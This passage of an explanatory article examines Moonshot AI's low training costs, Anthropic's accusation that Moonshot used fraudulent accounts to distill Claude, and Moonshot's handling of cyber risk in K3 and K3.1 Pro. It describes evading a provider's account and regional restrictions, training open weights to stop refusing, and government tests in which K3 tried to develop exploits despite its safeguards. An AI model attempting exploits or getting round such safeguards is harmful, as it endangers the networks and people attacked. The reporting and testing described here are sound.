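These savings apply mostly to running a model on long texts, and much less to training one. They also cannot explain the result that Zhang described in January 2026, because K2 used a form of full attention. K3, Moonshot's first flagship model to use the linear method, is built on "Kimi Delta Attention", the linear part of Kimi Linear, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports the company's claim that K3's architecture gives 2.5 times more intelligence per unit of computing. Even if that gain came entirely on top of Muon's, the two together would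 account for a factor of five, leaving a factor of twenty to explain.

Some of the rest probably comes from arriving later. A company that follows the leaders can read their papers, skip the experiments that failed and aim for performance it knows is possible. Some may also come from using "comparable" loosely. Six months after Davos, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reported that even the new model trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The last small gains in performance can be very expensive, so a model slightly behind the best may cost far less to build.

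### The accusation that Moonshot copied Claude

Another possible explanation for low costs emerged a month after the panel. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused Moonshot and two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and MiniMax, of illicitly extracting the abilities of its Claude models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic called distillation a generally legitimate method that labs often use to make smaller versions of their own models. But it said the three companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, breaking its terms of service and regional restrictions.

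Anthropic accused Moonshot of distilling Claude through more than 3.4 million exchanges, focused on coding, software tools and the reasoning that AI agents need, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*. These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot and holds the account records. Anthropic named no executive in its accusation.

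If the accusation is right, a fair count of Moonshot's "resources" would include some of what Anthropic spent to build Claude, though it is hard to judge how much. Even at a generous 10,000 tokens each, 3.4 million exchanges would come to 34 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the text on which Moonshot trained K2. But developers use such examples in the last stages of training, where a small amount of good material can greatly improve a model's skill at a particular kind of task. Distillation could therefore have helped Moonshot's models become good agents without accounting for most of the saving in computing.

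### AI safety

At Davos Zhang did not discuss catastrophic risk, regulation or alignment (making AI systems act as people intend). She came closest to discussing harm in her answer about education and jobs. The host did not ask about safety, and half an hour on economic policy left little time for it. Her remarks there give no basis for attributing any position on AI safety to her, including a lack of concern.

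Moonshot itself has made at least one public decision on the subject, concerning cyberattacks. Open-weight models pose a particular problem here. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block dangerous requests and close accounts, but once it publishes the weights, anyone can run the model privately and train it to stop refusing.

K3's safeguards were weak even before anyone tampered with them. British and American government testers found that the safeguards did not stop the model from trying to develop exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. But K3 was not among the best models at such work. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, according to NIST, the US standards agency.

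*Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Moonshot launched the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 4 November. This time the company removed cybersecurity material from parts of the training process but kept general programming tasks. It aimed to give the model fewer dangerous skills to begin with, which is harder to reverse than training it to refuse, although someone with enough data and computing power could still train those skills back in.

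K3.1 Pro kept most of its ability to find and exploit software flaws, scoring 81.0% on Moonshot's own test, against 90.5% for a comparable version without the restrictions. The company told China Daily that it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability." The newspaper did not attribute the decision to Zhang.
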